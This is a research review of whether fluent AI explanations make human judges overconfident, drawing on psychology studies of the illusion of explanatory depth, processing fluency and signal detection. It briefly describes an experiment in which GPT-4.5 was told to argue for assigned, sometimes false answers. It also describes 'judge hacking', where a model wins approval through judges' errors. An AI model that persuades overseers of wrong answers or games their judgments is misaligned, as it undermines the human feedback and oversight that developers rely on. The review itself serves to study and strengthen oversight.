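# AI explanations and human judges' overconfidence in their own understanding

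## The claim and the measures needed to test it

People mostly supervise AI systems by reading their output and judging its quality. These systems now also explain their answers, usually fluently. Psychologists have long known that people overrate how well they understand things, and that easy reading can make them more confident in what they have read. A clear explanation from an AI system might therefore make readers feel better informed and more certain while doing little to help them spot mistakes. This possibility matters for AI safety because developers rely on human judgments to train and check their systems.

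Suppose an AI system is asked whether a bathtub full to the brim, with a large block of ice floating in it, will overflow when the ice melts. It wrongly answers yes, explaining that the part of the ice above the waterline takes up no room in the water while frozen but has to go somewhere once it melts. A reader with no training in physics can follow each step, feel that the matter is clear, and approve the answer. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, so the level doesn't change. Everything in the explanation before the conclusion is true, but it leaves out that ice shrinks as it melts, by exactly the volume that stood above the surface.

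The explanation is invented, but the question comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked undergraduates this question and 29 others, then had them discuss five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. They had told the model to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, and had allowed it to lie. They chose the fifth question from those the student had felt least sure about. On that question, mean confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Confidence would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because items chosen for their low first ratings tend to be rated higher the second time, but a 55-point rise is large for that effect alone. The researchers did not ask the students how well they felt they understood the physics, or test whether they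 could use it on a new problem.

### Why people judge outputs

A mistaken verdict about a bathtub is harmless. Verdicts of the same kind also steer the training of AI systems. Nobody has a formula that scores an essay, a medical answer or a plan for an experiment, but people can often tell a good one from a bad one. Developers therefore show people a model's outputs, collect their preferences and train the model to produce more of what they preferred, a method that goes by the name of human feedback. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage of the process, from curating the training data to auditing AI systems and watching over them at work. The person who decides whether an output is correct or good is the judge. (In some studies the judge is itself a model.)

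This depends on judges who can tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as models become more capable than the judges. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Such judges can reward only what looks right to them. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), "human approval does not indicate correctness" on tasks that are hard to supervise. A model may then learn judge hacking, which means winning approval through the judge's errors rather than through better answers.

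Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Debate is one such method: two AI systems, often copies of one model, argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Debate is meant to make falsehoods easier to spot, because a capable opponent has every reason to point out the flaws. Researchers compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, possibly a wrong one, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Consultancy is closer to how most people encounter AI explanations, with no one arguing the other side. The conversations that Jones and colleagues set up take nearly the same form as consultancy.

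### Four links

The claim that AI explanations make judges overconfident is really a chain of four statements.

1. The explanation raises felt understanding, which is how well the judge says they understand a subject or a system.
2. Tested understanding does not keep pace. This is how well the judge does when they have to explain, predict or apply what they say they understand.
3. Verdict confidence, or how sure the judge is that a particular decision is right, rises beyond accuracy.
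4. The oversight process then accepts errors it would have caught.

Psychology gives some reason to expect a gap between how well people feel they understand something and how well they do when tested. People overrate their understanding of how something works until they have to explain it, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. They also tend to treat processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in information, as a sign that the information is true or that they know it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to chatbots for advice, argues that someone with "a model-generated feeling of insight" is less likely to look for outside verification because the issue already seems clear. This claim about behaviour is plausible but needs separate data to support it.

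Each step in the claim needs its own measure. A questionnaire can establish felt understanding, but tested understanding requires a test, preferably on a case that the explanation did not cover. A judge who had grasped the bathtub item would have a fair chance at another item from the set Jones and colleagues used, about a canoe floating in a swimming pool with a rock aboard. The question is whether the water level rises or falls when the paddler puts the rock into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while in the canoe but only its own volume once on the bottom. Of the 90 students the researchers tested on this question, 19% got it right.

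To test whether judges are overconfident in their verdicts, a researcher needs an answer key and confidence ratings that can be read as probabilities. Measuring the effect on oversight requires comparing how the same process judges the same answers with and without explanations. If the process has other safeguards that work, such as a second reader, a debate opponent or running the code, a credulous judge may not make oversight worse.

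Judges can also accept wrong answers for reasons unconnected with understanding. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues had the model argue against correct answers that students had felt, on average, 95% sure of. After a conversation, 42% of the students switched to the wrong answer. Other students saw only a one-line hint that named the wrong answer as correct, without reasons, and 17% of them switched too. These students had no explanation to misunderstand, but deferred or doubted themselves. An experiment that records only final verdicts would not distinguish them from people misled by a clever argument.

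### The subject, the model and trust

When a machine does the explaining, "understanding" can mean two things. A judge may understand the subject, here why the water stays put. Or the judge may understand the model, meaning how it arrived at its answer, where it tends to fail and how it would answer the next question. Trust is separate from both because it is a willingness to rely on the model, and people can trust systems they do not understand at all. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warned that more explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

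*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how easily people can feel that they understand a model. High-school graduates saw an AI system's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants gave a verdict on each answer, rated their confidence and their trust, and said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. One group read the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated on the way to the answer, and said it helped in 56.5% of responses. Another group read one-sided explanations, which argue only for the answer given, and said they helped in 83% of responses. A different model had written these explanations from only the question and the answer, so they could not contain any information about how the first model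 had reached its answer.

People's stated trust is a poor guide to their behavior. Jones and colleagues gave some students an adviser that was wrong four times in a row, and showed them the correct answer each time. On the fifth question they still took its advice 61% of the time, yet in the survey that followed they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

### Measuring overconfidence

Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of verdicts that are right:

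overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Subtracting accuracy from confidence makes sense only when both are on the same scale, and in many studies they are not. Palod and colleagues used seven-point ratings. Jones and colleagues used a scale on which zero means "unsure", but an unsure person choosing between two options has a 50% chance of being right, so subtracting the students' accuracy of 47% from their confidence rating of 76 would be misleading. As a rough conversion, if zero stands for 50% and 100 for certainty, a rating of 76 stands for 88%, which is still far above the students' accuracy.

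A person's rating of the AI's answer can also differ from their confidence in their own verdict. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants for the probability that the AI's answer was right. In their introductory toy example, the model gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.46, and a person who has read the model's explanation gives it 0.95. This rating matches verdict confidence if the person accepts the answer, but someone who puts the probability at 10% and rejects the answer is 90% confident in the verdict.

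### Separating discrimination from acceptance bias

Average confidence doesn't show which wrong answers a judge accepts, so a researcher has to count verdicts separately for right and wrong answers. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. An explanation that raises H and lowers F has helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. One that raises both may only have made the judge more willing to accept any answer.

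Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, splits the two rates into an ability and a tendency. Discrimination is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever their general readiness to accept:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Acceptance bias is that general readiness to call an answer correct, whether or not it is:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.31) is about −0.5.

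*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the model behind the formulas. Each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is right, and the judge accepts the answer if that evidence passes a threshold. The amounts for right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, with right answers giving more evidence on average. Discrimination is the distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centers. At c = 0 the judge favors neither accepting nor rejecting, and a negative c means that the judge accepts on weaker evidence. The formulas assume that both curves are equally wide, which is not always true.

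In this made-up example, a judge sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones without explanations, then a comparable set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 69% | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 31% | 50% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 67% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 85% |
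| Overconfidence | 1 point | 18 points |

Without explanations, z(H) is about 0.50 and z(F) about −0.50, so d' is close to 1. With explanations, z(H) is about 0.99 and z(F) is 0, so d' is about the same. The judge tells right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases, but has a lower threshold for accepting answers with explanations, and so accepts 19 more wrong ones. Researchers who reported only accuracy would have found a drop of two points and might reasonably have dismissed it as negligible.

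Accuracy can rise even as this happens. If 90% of the answers are right, the same hit and false-alarm rates raise accuracy from 69% to about 81%, and at the same mean confidence, overconfidence ends near 4 points. The judge still accepts half of the wrong answers, up from under a third. Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong for this reason. When an AI is nearly perfect, people who trust everything are right most of the time, so every kind of explanation seems to work.

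Leniency is not always a mistake, either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best threshold when someone checks AI-assisted work. The checker should flag a statement once the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from an error as from a true statement, where

β* = [P(true) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR is the value of leaving a true statement alone, and C_FA is the cost of wrongly changing it. V_H is the value of catching an error, and C_M is the cost of missing one. If nine statements in ten are true and the stakes are equal, β* is 9, and the checker should ignore most small doubts. If catching an error matters nine times as much as leaving a true statement alone, β* falls to 1. On this account, over-reliance means using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

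That paper counts caught errors as hits, the reverse of the coding above. The reversal flips the sign of c but does not change d'. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance of correct advice as a hit, but includes only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Rates with the same name are therefore not always comparable across studies.

Real data are also less clear-cut than the constructed case. In the exam study, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. By the formulas, d' rose from 0.16 to 0.44 and c fell from −0.18 to −0.42. Participants became more lenient and, if anything, slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is a little harsher than these figures support.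 However, with 25 people in each group, neither shift is well established. Their main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It fell from 47% to 44%, even though participants accepted more of the wrong answers.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found something nearer to a pure change of threshold. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A bare AI recommendation lowered the threshold, c, by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Neither discrimination nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge didn't affect their threshold. A hit in this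 experiment was a theme correctly spotted, so the lower c means that participants became readier to report themes, not necessarily readier to accept the AI's recommendations.

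## Experiments on how well people know what they understand

The best-known evidence for a gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they do when tested comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. In 2002, they asked people how well they understood everyday devices, had them explain a few, and then asked again. They coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for this gap. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a work in the philosophy of science, uses their experiments to argue that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, possibly among scientists too. Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) describes laypeople's grasp of how the world works as "remarkably coarse, full of gaps", and adds that most people overestimate it.

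### Rating, explaining and rating again

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure step by step.

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, with a causal chain connecting the steps.
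4. They answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right (for a lock, say, how to pick it).
5. They read an expert's explanation.
6. They rated their understanding again, on the same scale.

The third step is harder than it sounds. Each tooth of a metal zipper has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other. The slider brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle that lets each bump slip into the hollow of the tooth opposite. Once the rows straighten out behind the slider, the bumps can't get out. When the slider moves back down, a wedge inside it pries the rows apart. A person can zip up a coat for decades without knowing any of this.

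Participants gave lower ratings after writing their explanations than before. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size, Cohen's d, of 0.49, which other researchers had calculated from two of the original studies. Like d', Cohen's d is measured in standard deviations, so the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is about 1.8 points, that is a drop of roughly 0.9 of a point on the seven-point scale. A study comparing two separate groups would need 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting this moderate effect. Rozenblit and Keil's early studies had a few dozen participants at most, but they needed fewer because they compared each person's ratings before and after.

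The drop was larger for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil ran versions of the experiment with facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of movies), and people overestimated themselves less on all of these. Part of the reason may be that some knowledge is easier to check. People can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, but when they ask themselves whether they understand a zipper, something always comes to mind, and it is hard to tell how much is missing. The comparison also counts against the simpler explanation that people just like to look knowledgeable, since they would presumably like to look knowledgeable about capitals too.

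Carelessness explains some of the drop. When Rozenblit and Keil warned participants that they would have to explain some of the items, the drop shrank but did not disappear. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children, in experts, and in people's ratings of how well they understand government policies.

### Drawing a bicycle

Rozenblit and Keil's main measure compares two ratings that people give of their own understanding. In 2006, Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's knowledge directly. She gave them a sketch of a bicycle without its pedals, its chain and part of its frame. They rated how well they knew how bicycles work, drew in the missing parts, picked the correct version of each part from four pictures, and rated themselves again. Lawson counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. For instance, many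 people put the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

| Group | People | Any drawing error | Any error choosing pictures | Self-rating before (1–7) | Self-rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, no hint | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

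Nearly all of the non-experts had learned to ride. The group with the hint did worse mainly because it included more women, and women in these two groups made about three times as many errors as men. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the findings. Most of the experts could draw and identify the parts correctly, but Zemla and Corral (2024) write in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that most people, "including many experts", could not.

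The self-ratings were somewhat informative. People who rated themselves higher made fewer errors, with correlations of around −0.4 among the non-experts. But the experts rated themselves only about a point higher than the non-experts, even though they made far fewer mistakes. A rating of 4.6 out of 7 can't be converted exactly into a number of correctly placed chains, so Lawson's figures can't be used to calculate how overconfident people were. They do show that the knowledge people lack is often very basic.

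The non-experts' ratings hardly changed after the drawing task, and neither drop was statistically significant. Lawson had not told anyone whether their drawing was right, and someone who drew the chain in the wrong place without hesitating had no reason to feel less knowledgeable. Writing an explanation probably lowers ratings when people get stuck and notice it, but ratings may not change if people fill the gap with something false. The size of the drop is therefore an unreliable measure of how much people don't know, and it may not reflect their most confident mistakes at all.

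### Why people overrate their understanding

One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. Everyday language encourages this confusion, because someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. Zemla and Corral showed 329 undergraduates pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood the workings of each. Half of the students saw the whole device, and the others saw its parts, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. Students who saw the whole device rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw the parts rated it at 4.22. Ratings were lower with the parts in view for every device except the spray bottle, where there was almost no difference. In a second experiment without pictures, students who had answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms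 rated their understanding lower than students who had answered questions about functions.

The pictures could not have made the students understand a stapler less, but they seem to have changed what the students were thinking about when they gave a rating. Zemla and Corral did not compare the picture ratings with a test of what the students knew, so the lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The students may have given them simply because a disassembled stapler looks daunting.

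*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar contrast for policies. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work came to think they understood it less well, and their attitudes became more moderate. People who listed their reasons for favoring or opposing a policy showed neither change. Presumably they could list reasons without noticing what they didn't know about how the policy would work.

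Confusing function with mechanism can't fully explain the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with their mechanism. The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference just missed statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was only "a small factor".

Abstract thinking may also contribute. Keil and others have favored the view that people recognize the general causal pattern of a thing and mistake this for the ability to explain it. For example, they may know which disasters go with climate change and feel that they understand the warming itself, without being able to say how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. In an experiment by Alter and colleagues, some participants first explained why they do everyday things such as getting dressed, which encourages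 abstract thinking, and others explained how they do them. This changed the size of the illusion but not the first ratings, which it should also have changed if abstract thinking explains why people overrate themselves to begin with. Zemla and Corral suggest that explaining how to get dressed involves describing a procedure, which may not make people think about mechanisms.

The evidence is mixed on whether seeing a device's parts makes people rate their understanding of it higher. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more of their parts in view, and suggested that people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. Zemla and Corral found that exposing the parts lowered ratings. Their experiment is the better test of this effect because it compares ratings of the same device. When different devices are compared, those with mostly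 visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so people may rate a can opener above a television because it is easier to understand.

Lawson's study suggests why people might still misjudge how well they remember an object whose parts are visible. She let another 58 non-experts look at a real bicycle while they drew one. Their drawing error rate was 16%, compared with 44% in the comparable group without a bicycle to look at. People can get by with a poor memory of a bicycle because they can usually look at one, and they may not realize how much they depend on that.

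The same might apply to information that people can look up. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil had some participants search the internet for explanations, such as how a zipper works, while others did not. Both groups then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. The searchers rated themselves higher, though their searches had taught them nothing about those subjects. The researchers concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. Because the searchers might have been rating what they could find out rather than what they knew, the researchers also asked participants to choose the brain scan that best matched what their own brain would look like while they answered. The searchers chose scans with more activity, which suggests they thought the knowledge was in their heads.

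Other people's knowledge can have the same effect. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about newly discovered natural phenomena without explaining them. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher than people who learned that scientists did not. The difference disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so the effect depended on participants being able, in principle, to access the knowledge. Sloman and Rabb call this a community of knowledge. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* applies the idea to economics. Because economists understand international trade, many non-experts feel that they partly understand it too, so they think an economist could add little.

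Keil does not think this dependence is a defect in itself. He argues that scientists also have large gaps in their understanding, and that science works because they learn to draw on what others know. A person who overrates their knowledge of zippers loses little if they can find someone to fix a broken one. Overrating one's knowledge is riskier for a judge, whose job is to check the source that everyone else relies on.

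### What the drop in ratings shows

A lower second rating does not prove that the first was too high, because participants might have changed how they read the scale. Someone who first took "understand" to mean being able to use a zipper, and later took it to mean being able to explain one, would have answered two different questions honestly. Zemla and Corral's results make this plausible for people with no training on the scale. Rozenblit and Keil did train their participants, and showed them a detailed explanation of how a ballpoint pen works as an example of deep understanding. Zemla and Corral argue that people who still rate their grasp of function after seeing that example are misjudging themselves. That seems fair, although participants may forget one example over 48 ratings.

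Regression to the mean is easier to deal with. It arises when researchers select extreme scores, as they did in the bathtub experiment by choosing a question the student had felt least sure about. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* discusses this problem for a related finding, that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. The problem arises there because studies of that effect sort people by their test scores. Comparing people's ratings before and after they explain something requires no such sorting. Regression would also lower ratings after any task, but in the policy experiment, ratings did not fall when people listed reasons.

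The most serious rival explanation for the drop in ratings is that trying to explain something makes people humbler about their knowledge in general. Ethan Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood something unrelated. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people thought they knew less about how snow forms. If ratings fell only because people had found holes in their account of the zipper, their ratings for snow should not have changed.

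This result has several possible explanations. People may have learned from the zipper that they generally rate themselves too high, and sensibly lowered their other ratings. The drop would then still correct an illusion, but a broader one. They may instead have learned how demanding the scale was. Or they may have felt foolish and lowered all their ratings, even on subjects they knew well. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to test what people know about snow and see whether their rating before or after the drop was more accurate.

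The result from Meyers and colleagues also weakens some evidence that seemed to show people discovering specific gaps in their understanding. Explaining a mechanism lowers people's ratings more than recounting a movie plot does, but failing to explain a mechanism may also be more humbling. A stricter test would be to check whether each person's ratings fall furthest for the devices they explained worst.

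People also differ in how far their ratings fall. Researchers often measure reflectiveness with short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. The crackers cost 25 cents, though 50 cents is the answer that first comes to mind. Fernbach and colleagues found that people who did well on such problems overestimated their understanding of commercial products less than others did. Gaviria and Corredor found the same tendency among 255 college students who explained events from their country's history.

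They had set out to test what affects the size of the illusion. Half of the students made their first ratings under time pressure while holding patterns and syllables in memory, and this made no difference. It also made no difference whether people thought they ought to know about the topic, though the same two researchers had found such an effect in earlier work. In a later, exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks under load had larger drops in their ratings. But students who weren't trying very hard might both do worse on the tasks and have larger drops, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

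Together with Lawson's results, the drop is reasonable evidence that people initially overrate their understanding. It is still unclear how much they overrate it, and how much of the drop is specific to what they explained.

### When someone else has done the explaining

Nearly all of these experiments concern knowledge that people already had. A judge who has just read an explanation may have learned something from it, and if so is right to feel better informed. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, and cites Rozenblit and Keil. But Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own understanding dropped after they tried to do the explaining themselves. That is a separate question from whether readers overestimate what they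 have learned from an explanation.

Some of the proposed causes could nevertheless apply to a judge. A one-sided explanation gives reasons for an answer, and people in the policy experiment could list reasons without noticing that they didn't understand how the policies worked. An explanation on the screen also resembles Lawson's real bicycle, since the judge can look at it at any time instead of remembering it. Looking at the bicycle helped because its chain was in the right place, but a judge who relies on a faulty explanation in the same way will copy its errors.

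Access to an AI may make people feel more knowledgeable. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, extends the findings on internet search to questions people ask an AI, and predicts that illusions of deeper understanding will grow as such access becomes easier. It also suggests that people may think a source has given them a deep explanation when it has given them a shallow one. These are reasonable extrapolations, but Fisher, Goddu and Keil studied search engines, which mostly return pages that other people have written. A chatbot composes an answer to the user's own question, which could make users either more or less likely to mistake its knowledge for their own.

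Expert judges may be overconfident too. Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works. Experts do know more about their subjects, as Lawson's cyclists did, and may still catch more errors, but their sense of having understood an answer in their own field is also worth checking.

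A few studies gave people something to watch or read, which puts them closer to the judge's position. In one that Zemla and Corral describe, people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane and became more confident that they could land one safely. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another, Rhodes and colleagues gave people a flawed scientific report. Those who did poorly on problems like the one about soup and crackers reported a better understanding of the mechanism than the more reflective readers reported.

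## Experiments on ease of reading and the feeling of knowing

Readers can't directly observe how much of an explanation they understood, so they infer it, partly from how easy it was to read. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2022) give the usual account of why in *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*. Things people have encountered many times come to mind quickly and take little effort, so ease and knowledge tend to go together in everyday life. People therefore learn to treat the feeling of ease, or processing fluency, as a sign of knowledge.

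When a paragraph is easy to read because it is well organized, readers may wrongly take the ease as a sign that the paragraph must be true or that they must know the subject well. Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, review evidence of both mistakes. People are more likely to believe statements they can process easily, and people who read about politics in simpler language rate their own political knowledge higher. In a judge, the first mistake would appear as acceptance bias and the second as felt understanding.

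Psychologists distinguish perceptual ease, which comes from the font, contrast and layout, from conceptual ease, which comes from plain words, a familiar structure and a story in which each step leads to the next. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested perceptual ease by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged slightly more of the readable statements to be true. *Easy to Understand, Easy to See* (2026), a study of how people choose news headlines, treats the two kinds of ease as separate influences. A chatbot's answers usually appear in the same font whether they are clear or muddled, so the ease of reading them is mainly conceptual.

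Conceptual ease is harder to study than visual ease because plainer wording can also change how much readers take in, so readers of the plain version may have good reason to feel better informed. Changing the color of the text leaves the information the same, so it gives readers no good reason to change their minds.

A font can change how well people expect to remember words for reasons other than ease of reading. Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel found in 2008 that people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but they didn't. Michael Mueller and colleagues later traced this expectation mostly to a belief that large print is memorable, and found little sign that the large words were easier to process.

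### Lectures and videos

In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues had students watch one of two versions of a video, about a minute long, on why calico cats are nearly always female. The speaker and script were the same in both. In one version she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version predicted that they would remember about half of the content, and those who saw the halting version predicted about a quarter. Both groups actually remembered about a quarter, so only the fluent version made students overconfident.

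Later results varied. Carpenter and other colleagues (2016) used a 22-minute lecture and found that students rated the fluent lecturer much more highly but did not, overall, expect to do better on the test. Toftness and colleagues (2018) again found higher confidence without better learning. Wilford and colleagues (2020) found that a fluent lecturer could improve learning as well, perhaps because a halting one is hard to pay attention to. The most consistent of these findings is that people rate fluent speakers more highly.

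In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues reported an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For one topic, half of the students heard a polished lecture in which an experienced instructor worked through a set of problems. The other half tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solutions. For a second topic, the groups swapped. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a multiple-choice test after the group-work classes than after the lectures, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower.

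The researchers attribute this partly to the smoothness of the lecture, which let students follow each step without finding out whether they could have worked it out themselves. But the two kinds of class also differed in other ways. Students in the active classes had just struggled with problems, made mistakes and worked in an unfamiliar format, any of which could have lowered their ratings.

Carpenter's speaker and the Harvard instructors all gave accurate explanations, but *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* also tested a wrong one, which is closer to a judge's problem. The participants were 149 students starting to train as elementary school teachers, most of whom had done little physics. Each watched one of two videos about force, both just over two minutes long, with the same narrator, the same animation style and similarly simple language.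 In the correct video, the narrator explained that a force changes an object's motion, so a golf ball slows down because friction acts on it. In the other, the narrator said that a moving ball has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. Many people already believe something like this, since a bicycle stops some time after the rider stops pedaling.

| | Correct video | Wrong video |
|---|---|---|
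| Correct answers chosen, before → after (0–1) | 0.45 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| Misconceptions chosen, before → after (0–1) | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.65 |
| Belief that they had understood (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Students who had learned the wrong physics were as satisfied as those who had learned the right physics. The belief scale combined students' ratings of whether the video was scientifically correct and clear, whether they now understood force, and whether they needed to learn more about it. The researchers had expected the wrong video to produce stronger belief because it fits everyday experience, but the difference was negligible.

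Carpenter's experiment varied how smooth the explanation was and kept the content the same. The physics experiment varied the content instead. It shows that the students' confidence didn't indicate whether the explanation was true, but it can't show that ease caused that confidence, because neither video was hard to follow.

### Easy texts and the need for an expert

Judges also have to decide whether to accept what they read, a decision that Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have studied for over a decade. They worry that laypeople, who usually can't evaluate a scientific claim themselves and need to rely on experts, may forget this when a text is easy. They call this the easiness effect.

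Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, ran two experiments in which laypeople read arguments for medical claims. Some versions were full of technical terms, and others put the same terms into everyday words. The claims were fictitious so that readers would have no prior opinion of them. After reading the everyday versions, readers agreed more with the claim, felt more confident in their own evaluation, and were less inclined to seek an expert's help.

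Scharrer and a slightly different team then used real journalism in *When science becomes too easy*, which Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. The researchers asked 73 German adults to imagine that a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether some claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. For each of four claims, participants read a published article on the research. Two articles came from outlets for medical professionals and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*, and the researchers hid where they had appeared. Participants found both kinds credible, but they agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were less likely to say that they needed an expert. They were also more confident in their verdicts on those claims, though they still did not claim to be certain.

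Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016) quotes the researchers as suggesting that simplified accounts give readers "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". That is plausible, but a tabloid article differs from a medical digest in tone and detail as well as in difficulty, so the 2012 experiments are better evidence that the wording itself matters.

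Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, studied readers who already had an opinion. They recruited 43 students who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each student read four short texts about its causes. Two gave human causes (methane emissions and deforestation), and two gave natural ones (solar cycles and changes in the earth's orbit). One text of each pair was easy and the other was full of technical terms. Only the supporting explanation varied in difficulty, so the claim itself was always clear. Students made all ratings on seven-point scales.

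| | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, difficult | Conflicts, easy | Conflicts, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Confident of deciding from present knowledge | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Would find an expert and rely on them | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

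When the text fitted their beliefs, students who had read the easy version were about a point more confident in their own judgment and about a point less interested in consulting an expert. Ease made no significant difference when the text conflicted with their beliefs. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that people notice the limits of their knowledge when a text contradicts them, as they do when it is difficult. If this holds for judges, easy explanations would be most misleading when they support an answer the judge already favored.

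An easy text that fitted students' beliefs hardly changed their ratings of agreement with its claim, while a difficult one lowered them by half a point. Much of the gap may therefore come from difficult texts putting readers off, which complicates the usual description of the effect. Scharrer and colleagues did not measure students' confidence before each text, so their study cannot show whether easy texts raised confidence or difficult ones lowered it. The difference matters for AI explanations because the question there is whether a judge does worse with a clear explanation than with none.

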